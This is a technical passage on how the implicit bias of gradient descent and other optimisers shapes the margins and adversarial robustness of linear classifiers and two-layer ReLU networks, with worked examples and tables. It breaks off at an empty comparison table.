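
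The theorem assumes that training finds the global minimum of a non-convex loss. The algorithm is only guaranteed to reach a stationary point, where the slope is zero, although in Dohmatob's experiments this was always the global minimum. The comparison also covers only linear classifiers. On the 5 × 5 line images, every linear classifier can be made to misclassify at least one image by an ℓ2 perturbation slightly larger than 0.05.

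## Linear classifiers trained by gradient descent

An SVM is trained to maximise the margin. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), has no margin term, but gradient descent on it converges to the hard-margin SVM when a hyperplane can separate the training set. This is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one kind of solution among the many that fit the data. Other algorithms produce classifiers that resist other kinds of attack.

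### Why the direction converges to the SVM

A linear classifier without an offset predicts the sign of w·x. If z = y·x, the classifier is right on a training point when w·z is positive. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove the result for every linearly separable training set, every starting point and every sufficiently small step size.

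First, the weights grow without bound. Moving w along any separating direction lowers the loss on every training point, so the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with small steps drives the gradient to zero, which can happen only if w·z tends to infinity for every point, so the length of w must tend to infinity too. This growth does not affect the predictions, which depend only on the direction of w.

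As the weights grow, the points nearest the boundary come to dominate the gradient. When w·z is large, a training point changes w in proportion to exp(−w·z)·z. Suppose one point is at distance 1 from the boundary and another at distance 2. The nearer point has e⁵ ≈ 150 times the other's weight in the gradient when w has length 5, and about 22,000 times when w has length 10.

Eventually, the starting weights and the contributions of all but the nearest points become negligible, so w is a sum of the nearest points with nonnegative coefficients. This is the condition for w to be a KKT point of the hard-margin SVM problem, meaning a point that meets the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. The problem is convex, so the KKT point is the optimum.

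After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the SVM solution. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all training sets and otherwise grows at most like ln ln t. The logarithm comes from the shrinking gradient. If w = ŵ·ln t, the nearest points have a score of ln t and a gradient weight of exp(−ln t) = 1/t, and adding up 1/t over all steps gives about ln t again. Since the remainder is bounded while the length of w grows like ln t, the error in the direction shrinks like 1/ln t.

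### How slowly the margin grows

Suppose a hundred training points have z = (1, 1) and one has z = (1, −1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives every point a margin of 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent first moves almost straight towards (1, 1), because the hundred points outweigh the one, and the margin of the single point is close to zero. The second weight then settles at ln(100)/2 ≈ 2.3, where the two groups balance, while the first keeps growing. For the exponential loss, exp(−w·z), which behaves like the logistic loss once the scores are large, small steps give the following:

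| Step size × number of steps | Total training loss | Smallest ℓ2 margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.86 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.92 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

The loss falls like 1/t, but halving the remaining gap in the margin requires roughly squaring the number of steps. Ordinary training converges to the linear classifier that tolerates the largest ℓ2 perturbation of every training point, but a run of realistic length therefore stops well short of it. This may do no harm if the single point is atypical, because in the limit that point influences the boundary as much as the other hundred combined.

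Stopping when the validation loss starts to rise can also end training too early. If the SVM solution misclassifies one validation point, the loss on that point grows like ln t as the norm of the weight vector increases, although the margin is still improving. Soudry and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18 while its validation error fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%.

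Larger steps can speed up convergence. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, 2018) prove that, for the exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradient reduces the margin gap to order ln t/√t. Ignoring constants, this is about 0.014 after a million steps, compared with 0.07 for 1/ln t.

Changing the loss does not help in the same way. With a fixed step size, exponential tails give the best rate within the family of losses that Nacson and colleagues study, and losses with much heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin. If the loss falls only as a power of the score, the relative weight of two points in the gradient depends on the ratio of their scores. This ratio does not change as w gets longer, so distant points keep influencing the boundary.

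An offset b changes the limit. The usual way to include one is to append a constant feature of 1 to every input, but gradient descent then minimises ‖w‖² + b² instead of ‖w‖². With one training point of class −1 at −2 and one of class +1 at 6, the SVM threshold is 2, which gives both points a margin of 4. Gradient descent converges to a threshold of 0.5, which is only 2.5 from the first point. Subtracting the mean of the data before training restores the SVM threshold in this example.

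### Optimisers that maximise other margins

Gradient descent converges to the ordinary SVM, so it has the same weakness against ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose the training points are (3, 1) and (−3, −1), with labels +1 and −1. Multiplying either point by its label gives (3, 1), so gradient descent converges to the direction (3, 1). This classifier tolerates an ℓ∞ change of (3·3 + 1·1)/(3 + 1) = 2.5, where the denominator is the dual norm ‖w‖₁. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate tolerates a change of 3, which is the most any linear classifier can tolerate on these points.

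Gradient descent belongs to a family of algorithms called steepest descent. Each step is the change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest for its length, and the best change depends on the norm that measures length:

- With the ℓ2 norm, the best change is proportional to the gradient, which gives gradient descent.
- With the ℓ1 norm, it is best to spend the whole step on the weight with the largest gradient, which gives coordinate descent.
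- With the ℓ∞ norm, it is best to change every weight by the same amount, which gives sign gradient descent.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, on separable data with the exponential loss, steepest descent maximises the smallest score after scaling w to length one in the algorithm's own norm. Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, combine this theorem with the dual-norm formula for distance to the boundary. The trained classifier tolerates the largest possible perturbation of the training points when the adversary's norm is the dual of the optimiser's norm. For the two training points above, the limits are:

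| Optimiser | Direction of w | ℓ1 margin | ℓ2 margin | ℓ∞ margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.50 |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The differences grow when there are many weak features. In the earlier example with one coordinate of 1 and a hundred of 0.1, the ℓ∞ margin is 1 for coordinate descent, 0.18 for gradient descent and 0.11 for sign gradient descent. In simulations with more dimensions than training points, Faghri and colleagues likewise found that the gap between methods widened as the ratio of dimensions to points increased. (Their description of these simulations lists coordinate descent as the best method against ℓ2 attacks too, which contradicts their theorem and is probably a slip.)

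A small explicit penalty on the norm of the weights can replace the optimiser's bias. As the penalty tends to zero, the solution converges to the maximum-margin classifier for the norm in the penalty. An ℓ1 penalty therefore gives the largest ℓ∞ margin in this limit, whichever algorithm solves the problem.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running average of its recent size, so all weights change by similar amounts, as in sign gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) reports earlier proofs that Adam maximises the "ℓ∞ margin" of a linear classifier. Here ℓ∞ is the norm used to scale the weights, so by duality the classifier gains robustness to ℓ1 rather than ℓ∞ perturbations. For the points ±(3, 1), it has the lowest ℓ∞ tolerance in the table.

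These proofs leave out the small constant that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent on separable data, because the gradients tend to zero and the constant comes to dominate the denominator. Gronich and Vardi argue that in practice the constant is negligible throughout training, which makes the analysis without it more realistic. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, Adam had not reached the ℓ2 maximum-margin direction after two million epochs, whereas adding ordinary momentum to gradient descent did not change the direction it was converging toward.

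Muon, a more recent optimiser, treats the weights as a matrix and makes all nonzero singular values of each update equal. For linear classifiers with several classes, it maximises the spectral margin, which is the margin divided by the weight matrix's largest singular value (its spectral norm). An ℓ2 perturbation of length r can change the difference between two class scores by at most √2·r times the spectral norm. If the spectral margin is m, then no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than m/√2 can change the prediction on a training point.

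### The same linear function with different weights

Changing how a linear function is parameterised can also change the classifier that gradient descent reaches. A diagonal linear network computes w·x but trains vectors u and v, where wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². For the points ±(3, 1), we can set v to zero and minimise u₁² + u₂² subject to 3u₁² + u₂² ≥ 1. The minimum uses only the first coordinate, because increasing u₁² raises the score three times as much as increasing u₂² by the same amount.

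Keeping the squared ℓ2 norm of u and v small generally keeps the ℓ1 norm of w small, which favours robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) show in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* that minimising either quantity gives the same optimal value under adversarial training. Their convergence result guarantees only a KKT point, though they expect that global optimality can be proved.

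Faghri and colleagues use a result on implicit bias to show that gradient descent on a two-layer linear convolutional network instead favours weights whose Fourier coefficients have a small ℓ1 norm. The classifier it converges to stays correct on the training points under the largest possible perturbation when the adversary may change every frequency by up to a fixed amount. In their simulations, the network approached this optimum slowly.

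The guarantee does not extend to ordinary image classifiers. Faghri and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks from a public robustness leaderboard in this way, and all of them had almost zero accuracy at a radius of 20/255, measured on the Fourier coefficients. Perturbations of this size still looked small.

### The limit of adversarial training

In adversarial training against an ℓ∞ adversary with radius c, the worst-case score of a training point is w·z − c‖w‖₁, so gradient descent minimises the sum of

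ln(1 + exp(−w·z + c‖w‖₁)).

Suppose some linear classifier can withstand every attack of radius c on the training set. The weights then grow without limit as before, but now the points with the lowest worst-case scores dominate the gradient. Li, Fang, Xu and Zhao proved in 2020 that the direction of w converges to the solution of

minimise ‖w‖₂ subject to y w·x − c‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every training point (x, y).

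This robust maximum-margin direction is the ordinary SVM direction for a training set enlarged to include every permitted perturbation of every point. The optimiser still determines which norm is minimised under the constraint set by the attack.

When all training points have the same z, soft-thresholding z at c again gives the solution. For z = (3, 1) and c = 0.5, the direction is (2.5, 0.5), which has an ℓ∞ margin of 2.67. Once c reaches 1, the second weight is zero and the margin is 3. In the example with a hundred weak coordinates, training at c = 0.05 raises the ℓ∞ margin only from 0.18 to 0.24, while training at c = 0.1 raises it to 1.

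Adversarial training at a given radius makes the classifier tolerate perturbations of that size on the training points, but it may not make the classifier as robust as possible. Tsilivis and colleagues explain this as a compromise between two norms. The solution also minimises a weighted sum of the optimiser's norm and the dual of the adversary's norm on the original training points, with more weight on the second norm as the radius grows. At the largest radius that any linear classifier can withstand, all optimisers lead to the same set of solutions.

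If the two norms coincide, adversarial training does not change the limit. Against ℓ2 attacks, gradient descent converges to the ordinary SVM direction with or without perturbed inputs. Tsilivis and colleagues prove the general result for steepest descent in any ℓr norm with r ≥ 1, using the exponential loss and infinitely small steps. Coordinate descent therefore reaches the largest ℓ∞ margin at every radius the data allow.

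### Step sizes in adversarial training

The proof by Li, Fang, Xu and Zhao requires a step size of at most order e^(−Θ(√d)) in d dimensions, where Θ(√d) is a quantity proportional to √d. A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 colour values, so e^(−√d) is about 10⁻²⁴. Because progress depends on the step size multiplied by the number of steps, training with steps this small would take impractically long.

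*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) removes this restriction and proves convergence to the same direction for any constant step size. It also improves the bound on the error in the direction from order 1/√(ln t) to order ln ln t/ln t. At a million steps, these are about 0.27 and 0.19, ignoring constants.

The proof compares the weights with a reference path whose length and loss are known. Because the adversarial loss is convex, the proof can bound how far the weights move from this path. The component of w along the robust direction grows at least like ln t, while the perpendicular component grows at most like ln ln t, and their ratio gives the rate.

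Feng and Paudice show that this rate is the best possible in general. Their example has two training points of class +1, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), and a perturbation radius of 1/4. After the worst perturbation, the points become (1/4, 0) and (1/4, 1/4), and the robust direction is (1, 0). The second point lies exactly on the margin but doesn't help determine the solution. It keeps pushing the second weight upwards, but more and more weakly. Such points also cause the slower rate in ordinary training, so training may converge faster on typical datasets.

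In ordinary logistic regression, a suitably large step size can reduce the training loss after T steps to order 1/T², up to logarithmic factors. For adversarial training, however, Feng and Paudice prove that no step size guarantees a low loss after T steps on every training set. For any radius below 2 and any sufficiently large T, they construct a training set on which the loss after T steps stays above a constant that depends only on the radius.

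The training set is a single point with one coordinate of 2 and a very large number of tiny coordinates. The best weight for each tiny coordinate is zero, but the penalty c‖w‖₁ makes gradient descent overshoot zero repeatedly. Each overshoot is small, but together they can lower the worst-case score by more than the large coordinate raises it. The loss also increases infinitely often if training continues.

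The construction needs 16T⁴ tiny coordinates for T steps, or 16 trillion for a thousand steps, so we can infer little from it about problems of ordinary size. On any fixed training set that allows robust separation, the loss still falls at a rate of 1/t, up to logarithmic factors.

### Robustness on new inputs

All these limits concern the training points. A classifier can tolerate large perturbations of its training points and still fail on new inputs, as the nearest-neighbour classifier did on the two Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions. With 100 training points from those classes, the maximum-margin direction has an ℓ2 margin of about 5.8 on the training set but is only about 75% accurate on new inputs. An adversary with a radius of 2 can cause errors on about 90% of new inputs and on none of the training points.

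Tsilivis and colleagues study which norm gives better robustness on new inputs under ℓ∞ attacks. They assume that some linear rule labels every input correctly within the perturbation radius ε, and bound the adversarial risk of classifiers that maximise the robust margin. The bounds depend on whether the rule and the inputs are dense, with most of their d coordinates of ordinary size, or sparse, with only about k nonzero coordinates. For m training points, the main terms are of the following order, divided by √m:

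| Labelling rule | Inputs | Smallest ℓ1 norm | Smallest ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | d√(ln d) + εd | d + εd |
| Sparse | Dense | k√(ln d) + εk | √(kd) + ε√(kd) |
| Dense | Sparse | d√(ln d) + εd | √(kd) + εd |
| Sparse | Sparse | k√(ln d) + εk | k + ε√(kd) |

With d = 10,000 and k = 10, the last row is about 30 + 10ε for the ℓ1 norm and 10 + 316ε for the ℓ2 norm. The bias of gradient descent is harmless here without an attack but becomes harmful as the attack radius grows. If the rule is dense and the inputs are sparse, the ℓ2 norm has the better bound even under ℓ∞ attacks. Matching the optimiser to the attack is therefore not always best for new inputs, although it is best for the training points.

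These are upper bounds, so they cannot prove that one method does worse than another. Tsilivis and colleagues therefore compared the methods in simulations. They measured the generalisation gap, which is the accuracy on training points minus the accuracy on new inputs. When the training was adversarial, they measured both accuracies under attack. With a dense rule and dense inputs, gradient descent and coordinate descent had similar gaps after ordinary training, but after adversarial training on few points, the gap was over 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent. This is a much bigger difference than the bounds suggest. With a dense rule and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage.

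They also trained neural networks on MNIST against ℓ∞ attacks. When networks with one hidden layer distinguished the digits 2 and 7 at a radius of 0.2, sign gradient descent beat gradient descent by 4.1 percentage points in accuracy under attack. Both methods reached 100% on the attacked training images. With convolutional networks and all ten digits, gradient descent did better. Sign gradient descent was the worst of the three optimisers against ℓ∞ attacks in the linear examples above, so the ranking for linear classifiers does not hold for networks.

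## Two-layer ReLU networks: when a larger margin does not give robustness

For linear classifiers, gradient descent leads to the hard-margin SVM, which tolerates the largest ℓ2 perturbation of every training point. A similar theorem holds for many neural networks, but the margin in that theorem is a property of the weights, not a distance between inputs. On some data, training therefore reaches a network that fits every example but is far less robust than other networks of the same kind.

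The simplest networks with this problem have two layers. They compute the score

N(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_h·max(0, w_h·x + b_h)

and predict its sign. Each term is the output of one hidden neuron multiplied by an output weight v. The function max(0, z) is called a ReLU. A neuron is active when w·x + b is positive, and otherwise it contributes nothing.

### The margin in parameter space

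Doubling every parameter of this network quadruples its score, because the hidden outputs and the output weights both double. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its score by c^L. This network has order 2, and a linear classifier without an offset has order 1. Deeper ReLU networks are also homogeneous if they have no biases.

The predictions of a homogeneous network depend only on the direction of its parameter vector θ, which contains all weights and biases. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, therefore measure the parameter-space margin as the smallest value of y·N(x) over the training set, divided by ‖θ‖^L.

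Their theorem concerns gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss. Suppose that at some time the loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the parameter-space margin never decreases. The loss tends to zero, the parameters grow without bound, and their direction approaches KKT points of the problem

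minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y·N(x) ≥ 1 for every training example (x, y).

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the direction settles on a single KKT point and does not wander among several.

The problem has the same form as the hard-margin SVM but is not convex, so a KKT point may not even be a local optimum. Lyu and Li's proof for finite step sizes also requires a smooth network, which excludes ReLU networks.

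Dividing a linear classifier's score by ‖w‖ gives the distance to its boundary. In a two-layer ReLU network, how much the score changes when the input moves depends on which neurons are active nearby, so dividing the score by ‖θ‖² gives only a lower bound on the distance. This bound can be nearly exact for one network and thousands of times too low for another, so a network with a larger parameter-space margin can have a smaller input margin.

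Lyu and Li used this bound to suggest that longer training might improve robustness. They trained a convolutional network on MNIST for 10,000 epochs, and its parameter-space margin reached about 0.00018 with a constant step size and 0.0012 when the step size grew as the loss fell. Its ℓ2 robustness also improved noticeably on training and test images. Such gains within one run do not rule out a much more robust network that training never reaches.

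### Three networks for the same data

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) uses perpendicular inputs to show how the two margins can conflict. Suppose 2,500 training examples, half from each class, lie in 10,000 dimensions. Each example has the value 100 in a coordinate of its own and zeros elsewhere. Any two examples are about 141 apart, so no classifier can tolerate perturbations of more than 71 on all of them.

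One robust network has a separate neuron for each example. If an example's nonzero value is in coordinate j, its neuron computes max(0, 0.02·xⱼ − 1), which is 1 on that example and 0 on all others. On the others, the expression inside the ReLU is −1, so coordinate j would have to rise by 50 to activate the neuron. No perturbation shorter than 50 can change a prediction.

If we remove the biases and halve the weights, each neuron computes max(0, 0.01·xⱼ), and the scores on the training examples are still exactly 1 and −1. But any increase in an inactive neuron's input now activates it. If we raise the 1,250 input coordinates that correspond to examples in the opposite class by 0.08 each, their neurons together contribute 1,250 × 0.01 × 0.08 = 1, which cancels the correct score. This perturbation has a length of only 2.8.

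A network with just one neuron per class can also fit the data. With its output weight included, the neuron for class +1 computes

max(0, 0.009·P − 0.001·Q + 0.1),

where P is the sum of the coordinates that belong to class +1 examples and Q is the sum for class −1. The neuron for class −1 has P and Q exchanged. This network is a KKT point of the margin problem.

| Network | Parameter-space margin | Smallest perturbation that can change a prediction |
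|---|---|---|
| One neuron per example, with biases | 0.0002 | at least 50 |
| One neuron per example, no biases | 0.02 | 2.8 |
| One neuron per class | 0.75 | 2.0 |

(To compute the parameter-space margins, we scale each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights in opposite directions until they have equal norms. This leaves the scores unchanged and makes ‖θ‖ as small as possible.)

Among these networks, the larger the parameter-space margin, the lower the robustness. The biases that keep neurons inactive add to the norm of θ, and so does each additional neuron. The network with one neuron per class is no more robust than the linear SVM, whose margin on these data is also 2.0. A nonlinear network could tolerate perturbations 25 times as large, but the network at the KKT point does not.

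### One direction that flips every training example

Vardi and colleagues extend both halves of this example to inputs that are only roughly perpendicular. All inputs have norm √d, so their coordinates are about 1 in size.

For the robust network, they assume that the inner product of any two inputs is at most c·d in absolute value, for some constant c below 1. The neuron for example j has the output weight yⱼ and the parameters

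wⱼ = 2xⱼ/(d(1 − c)) and bⱼ = −(1 + c)/(1 − c).

The quantity inside the ReLU is then 1 on the neuron's own example and at most −1 on the others. Since wⱼ has length 2/(√d(1 − c)), a perturbation of length (1 − c)√d/4 changes this quantity by at most 1/2, and exactly one neuron remains active. The network therefore tolerates perturbations of order √d. No larger order is possible, because any two inputs are at most 2√d apart.

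The negative result requires inputs that are closer to perpendicular. Let p be the largest inner product between two different inputs, in absolute value. If the number of examples m is at most (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)) and each class supplies at least a fixed share of them, then a single vector

z = η(y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m)

flips every training example in every network that is a KKT point. Subtracting z from any class +1 example changes its score from 1 to −1 or lower, and adding z to any class −1 example does the opposite. The length of z is of order √(d/m).

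The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which express each neuron's weights as a combination of training inputs. If the neuron's output weight is positive, the coefficients are nonnegative for class +1 inputs and nonpositive for class −1 inputs. If the output weight is negative, these signs are reversed. Only inputs whose score equals their label, +1 or −1, can have nonzero coefficients.

The proof then shows that every example has a score of exactly 1. If an example's score were higher, its coefficients would be zero, so its score would have to come from its small inner products with other inputs. One of those inputs would then need a coefficient so large that its own score would also exceed 1. But then that coefficient would have to be zero, which is a contradiction.

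Subtracting a multiple of the label-weighted sum from a class +1 example lowers the input to every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input to every neuron with a negative one. This is because the inner product of the sum with any neuron's weights is dominated by terms of size d, one for each input in the combination. The cross terms add up to at most mp for each input, and the limit on m keeps mp well below d.

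Raising a neuron's input has no effect if the neuron stays inactive, so Vardi and colleagues divide the move into two parts. They prove that the inputs to neurons with negative output weights are at most slightly below threshold, so a short first move brings them all to threshold or above. Every further step then lowers the network's score. These neurons must have substantial weights, because otherwise the network could not classify the class −1 examples correctly, so a short second move lowers the score by 2.

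The perturbation is short because it changes the score through all m examples' directions at once. In the robust network, only one neuron is active near each example, so a small perturbation can change the score only along that neuron's direction.

When m is proportional to d, √(d/m) is constant while √d grows. In the perpendicular example with m = d/4, a perturbation of length 2 brings every score to zero for any d. The network with one biased neuron per example tolerates perturbations of length 50 in 10,000 dimensions and 500 in a million. In 10,000 dimensions, the perturbation of length 2 changes 2,500 coordinates by only 0.04 each and leaves the rest unchanged.

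The theorem holds for any number of neurons and any starting weights, as long as training fits the data. Since z depends only on the training set, the same perturbation works against every network that gradient flow might reach. Vardi and colleagues connect these properties to the well-known observations that one perturbation can often fool a trained network on many inputs and that perturbations designed for one network often fool others.

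### Beyond the limits of the theorem

The theorem covers two-layer networks in the limit of infinite training time, and it concerns the training examples, not new inputs. It does not apply to deeper networks, such as the convolutional networks that researchers have trained on synthetic faces.

The limit on the number of examples, m, is also strict. Perpendicular inputs allow m to reach about d/3. Ignoring logarithmic factors, random inputs of norm √d have inner products of order √d, so m can only be of order √d, and the perturbation then has length of order d^(1/4). In 1,000 dimensions, the exact condition allows only about five random examples.

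A corollary replaces this limit with one on the number of examples whose score is exactly 1. The training set can then be arbitrarily large and can contain clusters, but the theorem guarantees a perturbation only for the examples at the margin. The length of the perturbation depends on how many of these examples there are, which is known only after training.

Vardi and colleagues therefore tested much larger training sets. They drew random inputs in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000, gave them random labels and trained networks with 1,000 neurons until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰. The number of examples ranged from d^0.5 to d^1.5, which is about 32 to 31,600 when d is 1,000. They counted an example as being at the margin if its score was within 10% of the smallest.

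In every setting, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all the examples at the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Changing the number of neurons from 100 to 8,000 had almost no effect on the perturbation's length. The conclusion seems to hold well beyond the theorem's conditions, at least for random inputs. But the labels were also random, so the network had no rule to learn, and the experiments do not test whether a network that predicts new inputs well has the same weakness.

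### Clustered data and new inputs

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) prove that a larger margin can fail to give robustness. Their data consist of k equally common Gaussian clusters with centres of norm √d, and all inputs in a cluster have the same label. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of at most 1. The centres must be nearly perpendicular, but inputs from the same cluster can be close together, so the training set can be much larger than d.

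With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, or about 85 per cluster in 10,000 dimensions, every KKT network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly with high probability. This holds even if the network has far more parameters than examples. (The proof also sets an upper limit on the number of examples, but this grows faster than any power of d.)

The same networks are not robust. A single perturbation, a multiple of the label-weighted sum of the cluster centres, changes the prediction for nearly all new inputs. Its length is of order √(d/k) when each class has a fixed share of the clusters. It depends on the number of clusters k rather than the number of training examples, so more training data from the same clusters do not help.

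A network with one neuron per cluster tolerates perturbations of size √d/8 on nearly all new inputs. The neuron for a cluster with centre μ has weights 4μ/d and bias −2, so it responds only to that cluster. At a radius between these two values, the lowest possible adversarial risk is therefore close to zero, while the trained network's adversarial risk is close to 100%. Both networks have almost the lowest possible standard risk, so robustness on these data does not require giving up accuracy.

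A nearest-neighbour classifier would also be robust if the clusters were tight. With σ = 1/√d, inputs from the same cluster are within a constant distance of each other, while different clusters are about √d apart. An input therefore has to move a distance of order √d before its nearest training example has a different label.

The difference between the two radii appears only in very high dimensions. Even with perpendicular centres and σ = 1/√d, the assumptions allow at most 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions. Ignoring constants, √(d/k) is about 20 in that case, which is more than the robust network's guaranteed tolerance of 12.5. In a million dimensions, the assumptions allow about 1,800 clusters, √(d/k) is about 24, and the guaranteed tolerance is 125. With σ = 1, the assumptions rule out two or more clusters even in a million dimensions. Frei and colleagues thus establish how robustness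 changes as d grows, but not how fragile a network of ordinary size must be.

### What the neurons learn

The theorem of Frei and colleagues applies to every KKT network but does not describe the network that training produces. Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* that, if the initial weights are very small, the neurons end up pointing towards the average of the cluster centres in one class. Min and Vidal use perpendicular centres of length 1 instead of √d.

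When training starts from small weights, the neurons first change direction while staying small, then grow while keeping their direction. In the first phase, a neuron with a positive output weight turns towards the class +1 centres that activate it and away from the class −1 centres that activate it. All active centres affect its direction equally, so it approaches the direction of the average class +1 centre.

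Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this part of the conjecture for a network with fixed output weights. They analyse ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, so their proof does not rely on the slow convergence to a KKT point. They show that each neuron's weights approach a weighted average of cluster centres, with nearly equal coefficients for different clusters. With centres of norm √d, the resulting network fails at a perturbation radius of order √(d/k), while a robust network tolerates a radius of order √d.

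They also found a remedy that leaves the ReLU unchanged. If the training labels identify the cluster and not just the class, gradient descent learns the centres separately. Combining the cluster predictions into two classes gives a classifier whose robustness is of the optimal order. Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 showed that finer labels can improve robustness under standard training. However, someone has to know the clusters and label them.

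### A different activation function

Min and Vidal change the activation function instead. Their polynomial ReLU replaces max(0, w·x) with

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input of length 1, the polynomial version equals the ReLU output multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x. Inputs that point in a different direction from w therefore have much less effect on the neuron.

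This changes which direction the neurons learn. Suppose a neuron's cosine is 0.6 with one class +1 centre and 0.3 with another. With an ordinary ReLU, both centres pull on the neuron with the same weight. With p = 3, the weights are proportional to 0.6² and 0.3², so the nearer centre has four times the weight, and its share of the total grows as the neuron turns towards it.

Even if the network learns the centres separately, it needs the higher power to be robust. In the perpendicular example, the network with one neuron per example and no biases failed at 2.8 because many small activations added up. Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 from each class, and the network has one neuron of output weight 1 or −1 for each centre. A perturbation of length 0.5, spread evenly over the centres of the opposite class, moves the input by 0.071 towards each of them. With ordinary ReLUs, the neurons for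 those centres contribute 50 × 0.071 = 3.5, which outweighs the correct score of 1. With p = 3, they contribute only 50 × 0.071³ = 0.018. The adversary then does better by moving towards a single centre, and has to go about halfway.

Min and Vidal prove that the network of averages fails at a radius of about 1/√k, while the network of separate centres with p ≥ 2 is robust up to a radius of about √2/2 if the noise is small enough. For k = 100 clusters, these radii are about 0.1 and 0.71. The value √2/2 is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can protect both classes at a larger radius.

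Those results concern networks specified in advance rather than trained. The 2024 paper conjectures, but does not prove, that training reaches the network of separate centres when p is at least 3, and it supports this with an analysis of the early phase of training. If p is too large, nearly all activations vanish and training stalls. In a simulation with 1,000 dimensions, ten clusters and 2,000 neurons, training reached the averages with p = 1 and the separate centres with p = 3. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) later proved that gradient flow finds an optimally robust classifier for such clusters when the network has a polynomial ReLU, without adversarial examples in training.

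The polynomial ReLU also did better in the 2024 experiments on real images. One task was to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, which gives each class five natural clusters. As p increased, the network became more robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and its standard accuracy was slightly higher than with an ordinary ReLU. But the neurons did not learn individual digits, and the initial weights were not small, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that more varied hidden activations may be responsible.

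### How slowly gradient descent reaches a robust solution

Even when gradient flow leads to a robust network, gradient descent may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network with two neurons and one training example per class, at −1 and 1 on the number line. The score is

max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂).

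The optimal threshold is 0, which gives both examples an input margin of 1. The margin problem's only KKT point, up to scaling, has this threshold. Gradient descent with a constant step size of at most 0.5 also provably converges to it once the average exponential loss is below 0.5. But for almost all starting weights, the gap between the input margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps.

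After a finite number of steps, each neuron responds only to the example of its own class. An update then changes a neuron's weight and its bias by the same amount, apart from the sign. The threshold is

(b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero. The denominator grows like ln t, as the weights did in logistic regression, so the threshold approaches zero at the rate 1/ln t. In a nonlinear network, the biases could in principle move the boundary to the right place quickly even while the weights grow slowly. To rule this out, Smorodinsky and colleagues had to track the weights and biases together.

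Suppose training starts with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.4 and both biases at zero. Small steps give the following:

| Step size × number of steps | Threshold | Smallest input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10¹² | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Limit | 0 | 1 |

The network starts with the optimal threshold because its biases are zero. The neuron with the smaller weight then learns faster, since its example has the higher loss, and this moves the threshold away from zero. Bringing the threshold back to within 0.01 of zero would take roughly 10⁵¹ steps.

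Of 10,000 runs with a standard random initialisation, 2,368 reached a low loss, roughly the quarter in which both weights started with the right sign. The limiting numerator exceeds 1 in about 10% of those runs, so the example, where it is 1.2, is worse than most.

Smorodinsky and colleagues call the convergence prohibitively slow and argue that larger networks are unlikely to be faster, although they prove nothing about them. Slow convergence matters if one needs nearly the whole margin, but the network in the example never loses more than about a fifth of it. That loss is small compared with the factor of 25 between the robust network and the KKT network on perpendicular data.

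### Why the conclusions differ

| Source | Data | Activation | Training | Perturbation tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
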